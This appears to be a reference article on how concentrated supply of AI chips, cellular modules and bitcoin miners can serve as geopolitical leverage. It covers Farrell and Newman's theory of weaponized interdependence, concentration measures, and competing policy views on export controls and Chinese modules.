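# Concentrated hardware supply as geopolitical leverage: AI chips, cellular modules and bitcoin miners

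## What gives a hardware supplier leverage

Hardware supply is concentrated when one firm or one country makes most of the world's output of a device that others need. AI chips, cellular modules and bitcoin mining machines all fit that description. American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean firms control the main steps in making AI chips, while Chinese firms make most cellular modules and nearly all bitcoin miners. Governments worry about how a rival could use such a position, and they sometimes try to use their own.

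Leverage is the ability to change another state's or firm's decisions by threatening harm it cannot easily avoid. A supplier with 90% of a market has little leverage if buyers can find another supplier within weeks, or if a cut-off would ruin the supplier before it hurt the buyers. Conversely, the United States has far more power over the chip trade than its share of that trade would suggest. Concentration, the share of a product's supply that one firm or country holds, is therefore only a starting point for judging leverage.

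### The three products

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Data centres use them by the thousand, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives a similar figure of about three-fifths. There are also few buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

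A cellular module is a small board with a modem, a processor and firmware (built-in software) that connects a device to a mobile network. Manufacturers buy modules and build them into smart meters, payment terminals, trackers, surveillance cameras and routers. These uses drove recent growth in shipments, according to SemiMedia's *Global cellular IoT module shipments rise 17% in Q2*. A power company that installs a smart meter may not know who made the module inside. Chinese vendors hold around 90% of the market, according to IoT Business News' *Cellular IoT Modules Market Outlook 2025-2026*, and Quectel, of Shanghai, is the largest.

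A bitcoin miner is a machine whose chips can only compute bitcoin's hash function, a formula that turns any input into a number that looks random. These machines compete worldwide to find an input whose output falls below a set threshold. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's ledger and collects new bitcoin. Mining companies buy the machines in bulk and run them where electricity is cheap. Three firms that began in China, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, make well over 90% of them.

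### The stages behind an AI chip

Nvidia has no chip factories. Between the idea for a processor and a working AI server lie seven stages, and different countries dominate different ones:

1. Design: engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google and other mostly American firms work out the chip's circuits.
2. Design software: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of the programs with which engineers lay out and check those circuits.
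3. Lithography: machines print the circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the ones that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) for the finest patterns.
4. Fabrication: chip factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, print, etch and layer the wafers until they carry finished chips.
5. Memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough.
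6. Packaging: TSMC and a few others mount processor and memory together as one unit.
7. Servers: assemblers build the packaged chips into computers for data centres.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers need, that few suppliers perform and that is slow to replace. ASML's production of EUV machines is as clear an example as any. Server assembly fits the definition poorly because many companies do it. Seminara and Fernandez (2025) cite figures from the market-research firm IDC for the third quarter of 2025, in which Dell, the largest brand, had 8.3% of worldwide server revenue. The many contract manufacturers that sell straight to data-centre operators together had 59.4%. A government that controlled one assembler could inconvenience buyers only until they moved their orders to another.

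### Hubs and the states that control them

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), set out the theory that much later writing on such pressure builds on. It describes economic networks as nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to join where others already are, because a service with many users is worth more to each of them and because it is cheap to route everything through one centre. Over time a few nodes become hubs with many ties, while most have very few. It is then hard for any single user to leave a hub, because an alternative is useful only if others move there too.

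SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, is one of their two main cases. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s to make transfers cheaper and safer than telex allowed, and partly to avoid depending on a rival system belonging to a New York bank. They were not thinking about sanctions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

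A state with authority over a hub can deny others the use of it, or threaten to. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every cell. SWIFT has served both purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 the European Union made it disconnect Iranian banks.

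To use a hub as leverage, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, as well as laws and agencies suited to the job. The United States made American internet companies hand over data about foreigners on a huge scale. But it had no domestic institution that could order those companies to shut other countries out, so it had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. SWIFT was based in the European Union, but the EU's financial regulation was so fragmented that it could use SWIFT for sanctions only when its member states agreed unanimously.

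Farrell and Newman do not extend their theory to markets without a hub, where there is little to weaponize. The international oil market, for example, has so many participants that no single point controls it. They also distinguish their theory from an older idea in political science, that a state is open to pressure when it relies on another state for a particular good and has no substitute supplier.

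The older idea seems to fit two of the three products here better. A cellular module factory is not a hub in the way that SWIFT is, because a meter manufacturer that changes supplier does not need every other meter manufacturer to change with it. The same is true of a mining company choosing a machine. Parts of the AI chip supply chain come closer to being hubs. Competing designers from several countries all use TSMC's factories, and each new customer helps pay for the next generation of production, which draws in more customers.

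Chips also show how a state can control a trade in which it has only a small share. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, split the industry into four linked networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and the trade in assembled chips. The United States accounted for just 13% of the trade in assembled chips in 2019, and they found its position marginal in every network except design. Yet it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. Factories outside the United States relied on American technology, so Washington could set conditions on what they made and for whom. It did this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Without the rule, American dominance in design would have done much less against Huawei, because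 a Taiwanese factory could lawfully have kept filling the company's orders.

Even oil is less of an exception on this view. Beaumier and Cartwright cite the political scientist Emily Meierding, who treats the oil and gas market as three networks: sales, transport, and the finance that provides payment and insurance. The United States cannot do much through sales alone, but it dominates the finance network and can use that to keep a country from selling its oil.

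### Withholding and remote access

Withholding means using a supply position by refusing, delaying or licensing future deliveries. Remote access means a maker's ability to read data from, change or stop a device after selling it. (This does not include renting computing power in a distant data centre, which is called renting compute.) Worries about Chinese modules can be about either withholding or remote access, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

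An embargo on new hardware does not stop devices already in use. A smart meter keeps reporting the day after its cellular module is embargoed, and a bitcoin miner keeps computing hashes. Gas and grain are different, because the buyer uses them up and has to buy more the next month. A hardware embargo harms the buyer gradually, as old machines fail and the buyer cannot add new ones.

How quickly a supply cutoff hurts a buyer depends on how fast the buyer was expanding. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a buyer had kept pace with that growth and then received no more chips, after one year it would have about 30% of the capacity it would otherwise have had, and after two years about 9%, even if every chip it owned still worked. A power company that has just finished installing its meters might not feel an embargo on cellular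 modules for years.

Remote access works on devices already in place, so it could take effect at once and needs no shortage. World market share is a poor guide to this kind of leverage, because a maker with 10% of the market might have supplied every module in one port's cranes. The maker has leverage over the port only if it can still reach those modules. It needs a technical path into them, such as an update system it controls, and an owner who has not blocked that path. Finding another supplier is a slow defence, because the owner stays exposed until the last old device is gone.

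The two routes also have different consequences for the state that uses them. A state can withhold supply in small steps, holding up a few export licences and releasing them when it gets its way. Remotely stopping thousands of machines would be sabotage, and would give customers everywhere a reason to stop buying from that country. A state can read data (the panopticon effect) for as long as nobody notices, but it cannot use spying as a threat while keeping it secret. The information may be very valuable without necessarily giving the state leverage.

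### What a concentration index measures

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are in percent, the index ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose three companies make all the world's pumps, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. American antitrust authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

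If the two larger pump companies are in the same country, the shares counted by country are 80% and 20%, and the index rises to 6,400 + 400 = 6,800, even though each company's share is unchanged. The country version is usually better for questions about states, because an export ban binds every firm under the government that imposes it. *Leveraging Interdependence for Economic Statecraft* (Kristeri, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, applied the country version to each segment of the chip supply chain. It combined the index with a map of which firms depend on which, and concluded that the United States, and to a lesser extent South Korea and Taiwan, hold the strategically important positions.

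The result also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit calculations with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei sold 100,000 Ascend 910B chips in one quarter in early 2024, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s. Huawei's share of chips is therefore well above its share of computing capacity. Module suppliers can be ranked by units sold or by revenue. Telit Cinterion, a Western firm, is in the top five by revenue but not by volume in the Berg Insight figures that I-Connect007 reported.

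Even an agreed figure of 6,800 would not show how much leverage a supplier has, because the index leaves out how badly buyers need the product, how long a new factory takes to build, and what the seller would lose by refusing to sell. A market for garden chairs could score the same as one for lithography machines. The index is a sensible first check for antitrust authorities, who want to know whether a few firms could raise prices, but a foreign ministry can't use it alone to work out what would happen if deliveries stopped.

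### Replacement time and the cost of a cut-off

Much of the answer lies in replacement time, which is how long a buyer that has been cut off needs to obtain an adequate substitute at scale. The following formula and its numbers are this reference's own illustration, not an estimate of any real case:

target's loss = monthly loss × (replacement time in months − months of stock)

If the stock lasts longer than the replacement takes, the loss is zero.

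Suppose country S makes 80% of the world's valves and 80% of its lenses. Country T keeps two months' stock of each and would lose $100 million for every month it went without either one. It would need three months to replace S's valves and ten years to replace its lenses.

Withholding a product also costs S money. Suppose S earns $20 million a month in profit from selling each product to T, and T buys no more of a product for ten years after S cuts it off. S then loses $20 million × 120, or $2.4 billion, whichever product it withholds.

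| Product | S's market share | T's replacement time | T's loss | S's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | 80% | 3 months | $100 million | $2.4 billion |
| Lenses | 80% | 10 years | $11.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

S gives up $24 for every dollar T loses if it uses valves to hurt T, but if it uses lenses, T loses almost $5 for every dollar S gives up. The market shares are the same for both products, and so is the concentration index if the remaining 20% is split the same way.

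One more month of stock would eliminate T's loss on valves but reduce its loss on lenses by less than 1%. T could not realistically store enough lenses to cover ten years.

Real losses do not stay constant from month to month. A buyer will reduce its early losses by rationing what it has, keeping old equipment running, or buying through a third country. A partial substitute, such as a chip half as good, may become available long before an adequate one. In a fast-growing field, assuming a constant rate can instead underestimate the losses, because each month of delay adds a larger loss than the last.

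The size of the demand also matters. T will give in only if doing so would hurt it less than the cut-off, so even the threat over valves might win a small concession if T believed that S would go through with it. T probably should not believe that, given the harm S would do to itself. Sometimes a government withholds chips simply to slow a rival's weapons programme, not to win a concession, and it may then accept losses that would make no sense as bargaining.

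### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, drew three conditions for leverage from interviews with former American and Dutch officials about export controls on ASML's machines. The essay framed them for middle powers that face the United States or China, but they carry over to any state that wants to use a supply position:

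1. The target cannot easily find a substitute.
2. The target loses more from a cut-off than the sender does.
3. The sender can survive escalation, at least for long enough to matter.

Whether buyers can find a substitute depends on more than the number of other suppliers. Dylan also asks how hard it would be for a newcomer to enter the market, and whether buyers could use a different technology instead. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a near monopoly of the infrastructure for international communications, and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Farrell and Newman recount that Germany worked on wireless rather than trying to match the British cables one for one.

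How much a loss hurts depends partly on the size of the economy. In the lens example S comes out ahead in dollars, but $2.4 billion might be negligible for T's economy and a serious loss for S's, particularly if one company makes all the lenses and employs half a city. It also matters who bears the loss. The target knows that a firm that stands to lose a large customer will lobby its own government against the embargo.

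The loss formula does not include escalation. Dylan distinguishes vertical escalation, in which the target hits back harder in the same field, from horizontal escalation, in which it retaliates in another, such as finance or security. If S's lens factory runs on T's software, T can answer an embargo by switching off support, and S will soon have no lenses to withhold. If S keeps its savings in T's banks or relies on T's navy, T can retaliate there instead. Either risk could lead S never to make the threat, even if it meets the other two conditions.

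## Four views of concentrated hardware supply

Most people who write about these supply chains would accept the three conditions above but give governments conflicting advice. Some want a state that holds a chokepoint to use it. Others want it to keep selling so that its customers stay dependent. Those who take the buyer's perspective want a rival's hardware out of their country, and a number of scholars think governments expect too much of chokepoints in general. Many people hold two of these views, usually about different products.

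### Hold chokepoints and use them

Much of the American case for strict chip controls rests on what China might do with a chip industry of its own. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, compares a China that dominates chipmaking with OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. As Pottinger writes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, his aim is less to stop China from buying chips than to stop it from winning a large share of the market and then cutting off democracies. He calls this policy "constrainment". (He would still try to keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers and advanced weapons.)

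Constrainment works mainly through the tools for making chips. Chinese manufacturers of chip equipment buy power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from American, Japanese and European firms. If those firms stopped deliveries, the Chinese manufacturers would struggle to build machines, and China would still need foreign ones. Pottinger would also stop ASML from selling China the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print older kinds of chip, which are used in cars, power equipment and most weapons. He suggests the Dutch government could do this without a formal ban, because ASML has a waiting list and could serve other customers first.

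Pottinger concedes that export controls tend to delay a rival rather than stop it, but he thinks the delay is worthwhile. He cites a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Pottinger also hopes to prevent a war, because China's leaders would be less confident that their economy could survive the consequences of attacking Taiwan if it still relied on foreign chips and tools.

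The Cold War offers a precedent. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, says the United States crippled Soviet development of precision-guided weapons by denying the Soviet Union chip technology. Kumar also says this cost the Soviets the Cold War, which is a lot to attribute to chips. Today, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

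Some researchers value concentrated chipmaking because it could also help governments regulate AI. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Inspectors can detect large data centres, sellers can refuse to supply someone, and both can count chips. Because few firms make advanced chips, a government needs only their cooperation to find out who has a lot of computing power or to attach conditions to it. These researchers focus more on safety rules than on contests between states, but a government can use the same chokepoint to enforce safety rules or geopolitical demands. Both would be harder to enforce if many countries made the chips.

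Supporters of economic pressure think only some large market shares are worth using. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Edward Fishman (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposes three tests for a true chokepoint. Two of them are close to Dylan's conditions about substitutes and about who loses more. The third is that one country or a group of close allies must hold a near-monopoly. Fishman reasons that the United States takes about 13% of the world's imports, so a country that loses the American market can still sell to almost 90% of the world, whereas a buyer who loses a supplier with 90% of a market has only a tenth of the supply left.

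A government also has to decide when to use a chokepoint, and Fishman shows that the timing depends on the government's goal. If the United States wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening to cut China off from American technology, it should sell China as much as it can beforehand to make the threat frightening. If it wants to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut China off now, while China is still building up its forces, which means withholding the same chips that the first strategy would sell.

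China's leader, Xi Jinping, described a strategy of this kind to a Communist Party commission in April 2020, in *Major Issues Concerning China’s Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*. He said China should strengthen industries in which it was already ahead, such as high-speed rail, power equipment and communications equipment, "tighten international production chains' dependence on China", and develop some "assassin's mace" technologies. "Assassin's mace" is a Chinese expression for a weapon that settles a fight.

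Xi presented this as self-defence, but English readers can easily miss that because the translations disagree. In the Chinese text, foreign dependence on China is meant to let it retaliate against foreigners who deliberately cut off its supplies, and to deter them from trying. The translation published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reverses the meaning, so that China deters others by cutting off *their* supplies. Xi's official English text (2021) keeps the defensive meaning but softens the rest, replacing the tightening of others' dependence with deepening "China's involvement in global industrial chains" and omitting the assassin's mace. In both versions Xi also condemns the "weaponization" of supply chains.

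Pottinger's quotation preserves the speech's defensive meaning, but he replies that China also uses such dependence offensively. It has restricted trade with Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and others to try to change their laws, policies or court decisions, sometimes successfully. Both men may be right about the speech. A supply position strong enough to deter an embargo can also back up a demand, and foreign governments can only guess which way China will use it.

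Smaller countries can hold this view too. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that great powers were treating supply chains as "vulnerabilities to be exploited", and Fishman reads him as calling on other countries to band together. But a country like the Netherlands or Taiwan can also hope to make something that both great powers need. It could then bargain with either from a stronger position than its size would suggest, and might never have to withhold it.

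### Sell to keep buyers dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also sees China as dependent on foreign chips, and he wants to preserve that dependence by selling to China. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he again defended these sales in written remarks ahead of questioning by Congress in December 2026. According to EconoTimes, he argues that licensed sales preserve American influence in China's AI market, whereas restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market of its own.

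A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose Chinese cloud companies have $10 billion to spend on AI chips and would spend $8 billion with Nvidia and $2 billion with Huawei if they were free to choose. If the United States bans Nvidia's sales, Huawei could take in as much as $10 billion, five times what it would have without the ban. It would also gain customers who report faults and write software for its chips. Nvidia would lose $8 billion that could have helped pay for its next designs. The example assumes that Huawei can make all the chips its new customers want. If it can't, the ban causes a shortage in China, which is what supporters of strict controls want.

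Software makes the dependence stronger. Engineers write AI programs with a chip designer's own tools, and Nvidia's, called CUDA, are the most common. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. Each year of buying Nvidia's chips adds to that code, so switching gets harder even if a rival chip becomes just as fast. The same argument applies outside China, where a data centre that can't get Nvidia's chips might buy Huawei's instead.

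Some American officials agree. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips. Fishman thinks this makes sense if the aim is deterrence, because the United States would build up a threat and hold it in reserve.

Huang supports some conditions on sales. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make companies that rent out its advanced chips verify their users' identities and locations. It also promised to apply an American licensing rule to data centres around the world that serve restricted countries (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

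Selling AI chips to China to gain leverage has two serious difficulties. First, each sale makes China more dependent on future deliveries, but it also gives China more computing power today, including for military work, and a later embargo would not take that away. Second, China would fall behind after a cut-off, but a government planning a short war might not care much how its data centres compare in two years.

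The other difficulty is that China may replace foreign chips no matter how many it is allowed to buy. Pottinger traces the policy back to 2014, eight years before the American controls of October 2022, when China's State Council set a goal of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. He also cites an estimate that China had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies for the industry by 2017, and a report of about $150 billion more in late 2022. He writes that Chinese firms buy foreign equipment under a policy of absorbing the technology and then displacing it, as China has already done with high-speed trains and telecommunications. If he is right, Chinese chipmakers don't depend on revenue from customers to stay in business, so competition from foreign chips won't drive them out. Huang could answer that subsidizing factories can't make engineers want to use the chips.

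### Remove dependence on a rival's hardware

Charles Parton, a former British diplomat, calls Chinese dominance of cellular modules "Rare Earths 2.0". Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and many other parts, and China refines about 90% of them. In *The Threat from Chinese cellular (IoT) Module Companies*, his testimony to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, Parton (2025) argued that a Chinese monopoly of modules would be worse, because modules go into vehicles, power grids, factories, payment terminals and almost everything else that businesses connect to a network. He imagines China threatening to cut off a Western country's supply of modules unless its government reconsiders its policy on Taiwan or trade.

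Parton warns of a monopoly that China does not yet have. He puts its share of module shipments at around 69%, well below the 90% in IoT Business News' count, and expects it to rise. A foreign manufacturer told him that foreign and Chinese firms pay about the same for the chipset, which is most of the cost of a module. Yet Chinese modules are consistently about 20% cheaper, which Parton attributes to state support as well as efficient manufacturing. Some Western competitors have already left the market, including the Swiss company u-blox, which closed its module business. Buyers can still find other suppliers today, but that doesn't answer Parton's worry that those suppliers will be gone when the threat comes.

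He ranks two other dangers below dependency. Both rely on remote access to the modules, which doesn't require a monopoly. Manufacturers update a module's firmware over the air, and nobody can inspect every update for malicious code. He fears that in a crisis China could use an update to stop trucks, cranes or pipelines. China could also collect data from cameras and sensors in the same device as the module.

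The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, emphasizes sabotage more than shortages. FDD's *The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (2026) describes how China might disrupt the ports and transport networks that American forces would need to reach a war over Taiwan. China could "blind" the owners by cutting their connection to their own equipment, without damaging it. FDD calls these risks "so far, hypothetical", but considers the possible harm catastrophic.

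Members of Congress have raised the same concern. In 2023 the House select committee asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about the security of Chinese modules. In 2024 the select committee and the House homeland security committee reported on ship-to-shore cranes from the Chinese manufacturer ZPMC. According to FDD, the committees found undisclosed modules in cranes at American ports and warned that China could use them for espionage.

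FDD wants the Defense Department to search its own infrastructure for Chinese modules and to stop buying them within a year. It also wants the FCC to put their makers on its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new authorisation for sale. FDD regards American buying power as a kind of leverage, because if large American buyers refuse Chinese modules, Western manufacturers get more orders and are more likely to survive.

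How far such a policy has to go depends on the danger. Fishman wants to weaken China's hold on critical goods by setting up other sources that could expand quickly in a crisis. He thinks replacing Chinese products altogether would be very expensive and unnecessary. Alternative sources could be enough if China withheld supplies, but they would not address the danger from a Chinese module already inside a crane.

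Parton argues that moving production out of China does not by itself remove the danger. Eagle Electronics makes modules in Ohio with American money, but it uses Quectel's technology. Parton considers such modules as dangerous as ones made in Shanghai unless Quectel has handed over the complete source code and plays no part in later updates.

Xi's speech called for this kind of defence in China too, with at least one alternative source for every important product and supply channel. Pottinger worries that the United States could come to depend on China for older chips too. He fears that China, shut out of advanced production, could flood the world with cheap older chips until other makers gave up. He wants tariffs to help American and allied firms keep making them.

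### Expect less from chokepoints

Farrell and Newman, who set out the theory of how states use hubs, now criticise how governments apply it. In October 2026 they and the political scientist Yeling Tan published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Farrell (2026) summarises in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. The "chokepoint view" is the belief that a great power should control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its adversaries. Farrell sees it in the Biden and Trump administrations and in Xi's thinking. The three argue that its proponents overlook what happens when many countries act on it at once.

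They compare the result with the security dilemma, an idea the political scientist Robert Jervis developed decades ago. A state buys missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the missiles are only for defence, so it buys some too. The first state then has more to fear than before, and both have less money. David Bulman and Matt Ferchen each independently called the economic version the "economic security dilemma". In that version, states build up control over supplies, and each new embargo or stockpile gives other states a reason to do the same.

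In a speech, Xi called for making foreigners depend on China so that they won't dare to cut it off. Pottinger reads the speech as a plan that China could use for coercion, and asks for tighter controls on chip equipment. Even if both men are acting in good faith, a Chinese official who reads Pottinger will find another reason to do as Xi said.

Farrell's example is the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would stop ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron from selling DUV machines to China. Farrell warns that it could lead to retaliation, most obviously through restrictions on rare earths. In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell said that he and Newman had never expected American control of hubs to be stable. They thought other powers would defend themselves or retaliate unless the United States used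 that control with great care.

*The Age of Strategic Exclusion* (Gill-Tiney, 2026) provides some statistical evidence that shutting rivals out leads to conflict. It examines disputes involving rising powers between 1816 and 2010, including cases in which a state tried to dominate a smaller country or territory and keep other major powers out. Such an attempt raised the probability of violent conflict with another major power by 12.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.7%. The place itself was rarely worth a war, but rivals fought partly because they feared that giving way would invite the same treatment elsewhere. These estimates don't apply to a ban on lithography machines, which involves no occupation, but China's leaders might well draw a similar lesson about what the United States will withhold next.

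Critics also argue that each use of a chokepoint weakens it, because buyers look for substitutes. Bystanders can react as strongly as the target. Fishman recounts that when the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of its financial system in 2014, Chinese leaders saw that they could be next. In 2015 China launched CIPS, a system for payments in its own currency. CIPS now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions and is still far smaller than SWIFT. But China only needs a system it could expand quickly if the United States cut it off, not one that replaces SWIFT in normal times.

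Fishman accepts this argument but still supports economic pressure. He wants governments to save it for true chokepoints, impose it in full rather than gradually, and coordinate with allies. He thinks gradual restrictions are the worst choice because each step warns the target and gives it time to adapt. Governments can also do harm by rushing to protect themselves separately. Fishman cites research by the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared market makes it less valuable to those that remain, giving them a reason to leave too.

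Another argument is that a supplier may gain more by leaving its leverage unused, because dependence makes war too damaging to start. Pham and Scholten (2026) apply this to Taiwan in *The Chain of Peace*. An invader can seize an oil field and pump the oil, but a captured TSMC factory would soon be useless without Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals. Pham and Scholten conclude that this interdependence discourages an invasion, and that broad export controls weaken the deterrent by forcing China to learn to do without its foreign suppliers. Once cut off, China has less to lose by going to war. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses, and publish the conditions under which each control would end.

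Research on trade and war gives this some support. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a paper by Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner found that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their probability of armed conflict by roughly 30%. That finding concerns trade in general, however, and Pham and Scholten themselves think the volume of trade matters much less than whether either side could replace what it buys. They note that Russia's large energy exports did not stop it from invading Ukraine. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies questions the more basic assumption that trade ends when a war begins. If enemies keep trading, leaders have less reason to fear war disrupting their supplies, so dependence deters them less.

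None of this settles what a single government should do if its rival won't show restraint. The security dilemma is a trap because each state's choice makes sense on its own. If China was going to seek self-sufficiency anyway, as Pottinger believes, American restraint would not have prevented it. Gill-Tiney allows for this by accepting that states should shut a rival out of things that materially strengthen its military. In other areas, he wants them to find more suppliers and build up their own industry without trying to deprive anyone else.

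### Where the views overlap

The US government restricts sales of AI chips to China and also treats dependence on Chinese modules as a danger. The Defense Department has listed Quectel as a Chinese military company, which Quectel is contesting. The two policies are reasonably consistent, since anyone who believes that chokepoints are powerful has reason to keep their own and escape everyone else's. Xi called for China to do both in the same speech.

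Holding two views about one product is harder. Fishman describes a camp in the Trump administration, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, that wants to tighten restrictions on AI chips to slow China down. Lutnick's camp wants to loosen them to keep China buying. Pham and Scholten point out that a government that keeps changing its policy loses the main benefit of strict controls, since they gain time only if they stay in place. It also gets little of the benefit of selling, because a buyer that expects another ban will stock up on chips while it works on a replacement.

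Huang and the critics of chokepoints both predict that restrictions will speed up Chinese substitutes, and Huang, Pham and Scholten all want China to keep buying. But Lutnick is also seeking leverage through his plan. If American officials say publicly that they want China addicted, Chinese officials can respond to that threat just as they would to an embargo.

### The questions that divide them

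Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of war is acceptable for the sake of a lead in AI. Much of it, though, comes down to six questions of fact:

1. Can buyers switch? Fishman gives medical masks as a warning against guessing from market share. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and shops ran out when China curbed exports. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. If modules and bitcoin miners are like masks, China can cause a few bad months by withholding them. If they are more like refined rare earths, Parton is right to worry.

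2. Can makers reach devices that they have already sold? FDD's case depends heavily on this, and so does a good part of Parton's. It also matters how much harm a manufacturer could do once inside.

3. Can China replace foreign chips, and how soon? If it needs only a few years, strict controls gain little time and may hand Huawei its customers. If it needs much longer, the United States can keep its lead without selling anything. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

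4. Do the controls hold? Buyers can smuggle chips, order them through a third country or rent compute abroad, and governments can lose interest in enforcement. A leaky embargo could be worse than either strict controls or open sales, because the target gets many of the chips and still has every reason to replace them.

5. Who commands the supplier? The United States does not own ASML, and has had to press the Dutch government to restrict its exports. An ASML vice-president, asked by the *New Yorker* about being a chokepoint, said "I don't want to be choked", as Farrell recounts. With modules the question is whether the Chinese government could order Quectel to harm its own customers, and whether a factory in Ohio would put the product beyond its reach.

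6. What does retaliation cost? The economist Adam Posen argued in 2025 that China has "escalation dominance" over the United States, meaning that it can answer any economic weapon with a stronger one. Fishman disagrees. He thinks that American chokepoints, including advanced chip technology, are much harder to overcome than Chinese ones, and that what the United States lacks is the willingness to put up with economic pain.

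## Cellular modules and whether buyers can switch

Cellular modules are harder to replace than the medical masks in Fishman's example, because engineers design a circuit board around a module, and regulators and mobile operators then test the result. They are still far easier to replace than advanced AI chips, because more than 60 companies make modules, and the modem chip, the hardest part to make, often comes from an American or Taiwanese company. A Chinese cut-off could do serious harm for perhaps a year or two, but probably not for a decade.

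### Inside a module

The modem chip turns data into signals that a mobile network can carry. The module maker adds memory, power circuits and connections for an antenna and a SIM card, writes the firmware, and gets the finished board certified. Device makers can then connect a meter or a payment terminal without designing a radio. They can also skip the module and put a modem chip directly on their own circuit board. About 17% of cellular connections between machines work that way, according to IoT Business News' *Cellular IoT Module Shipments Grew 23% in Q1 2025*.

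Fibocom, a Shenzhen company second to Quectel in revenue, makes a module for meters and trackers that is smaller than a postage stamp. One chip holds the modem, the radio, the power management and 8 megabytes of working memory. Fibocom puts 16 megabytes of storage on a separate chip so customers can change memory suppliers without replacing the module, according to China Money Network's *China’s Fibocom Pitches Cat M Module as a Buffer against Memory* (2026), which draws on Fibocom's promotional material.

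In 2025 the American company Qualcomm earned 73% of global revenue from modem chips for connected devices, according to IoT Analytics' *Cellular IoT market update 2026* (2026). Three Chinese companies, Unisoc, ASR and HiSilicon, together had 21%, and Taiwan's MediaTek had 3%. The market-research firm Techno Systems Research, in an analysis published by IoT Business News, puts Chinese firms' share of the chip market much higher, at about 85%. That estimate excludes cars, PCs and broadband equipment, many of which need expensive 5G chips, and is probably based on the number of chips rather than revenue.

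Chinese companies dominate the cheap end of the market, especially LTE Cat 1 bis, a simple form of 4G for trackers, cameras and payment terminals. Computer Weekly's *Cellular IoT gains new heights in 2025* reports that Qualcomm has kept a large share of fast 4G and 5G. No Chinese company makes chips for LTE-M, a low-power standard used mostly in Western countries.

Chinese module makers buy from all these chip suppliers, but their modules with Qualcomm chips sell best in the West, according to ABI Research's *The Implications of U.S. Tariffs on the Competitive Landscape for Cellular Modules* (2025). At a trade fair in Vienna in October, Fibocom (2026) showed its flagship 5G broadband module with a MediaTek chip and another 5G module with a Qualcomm chip.

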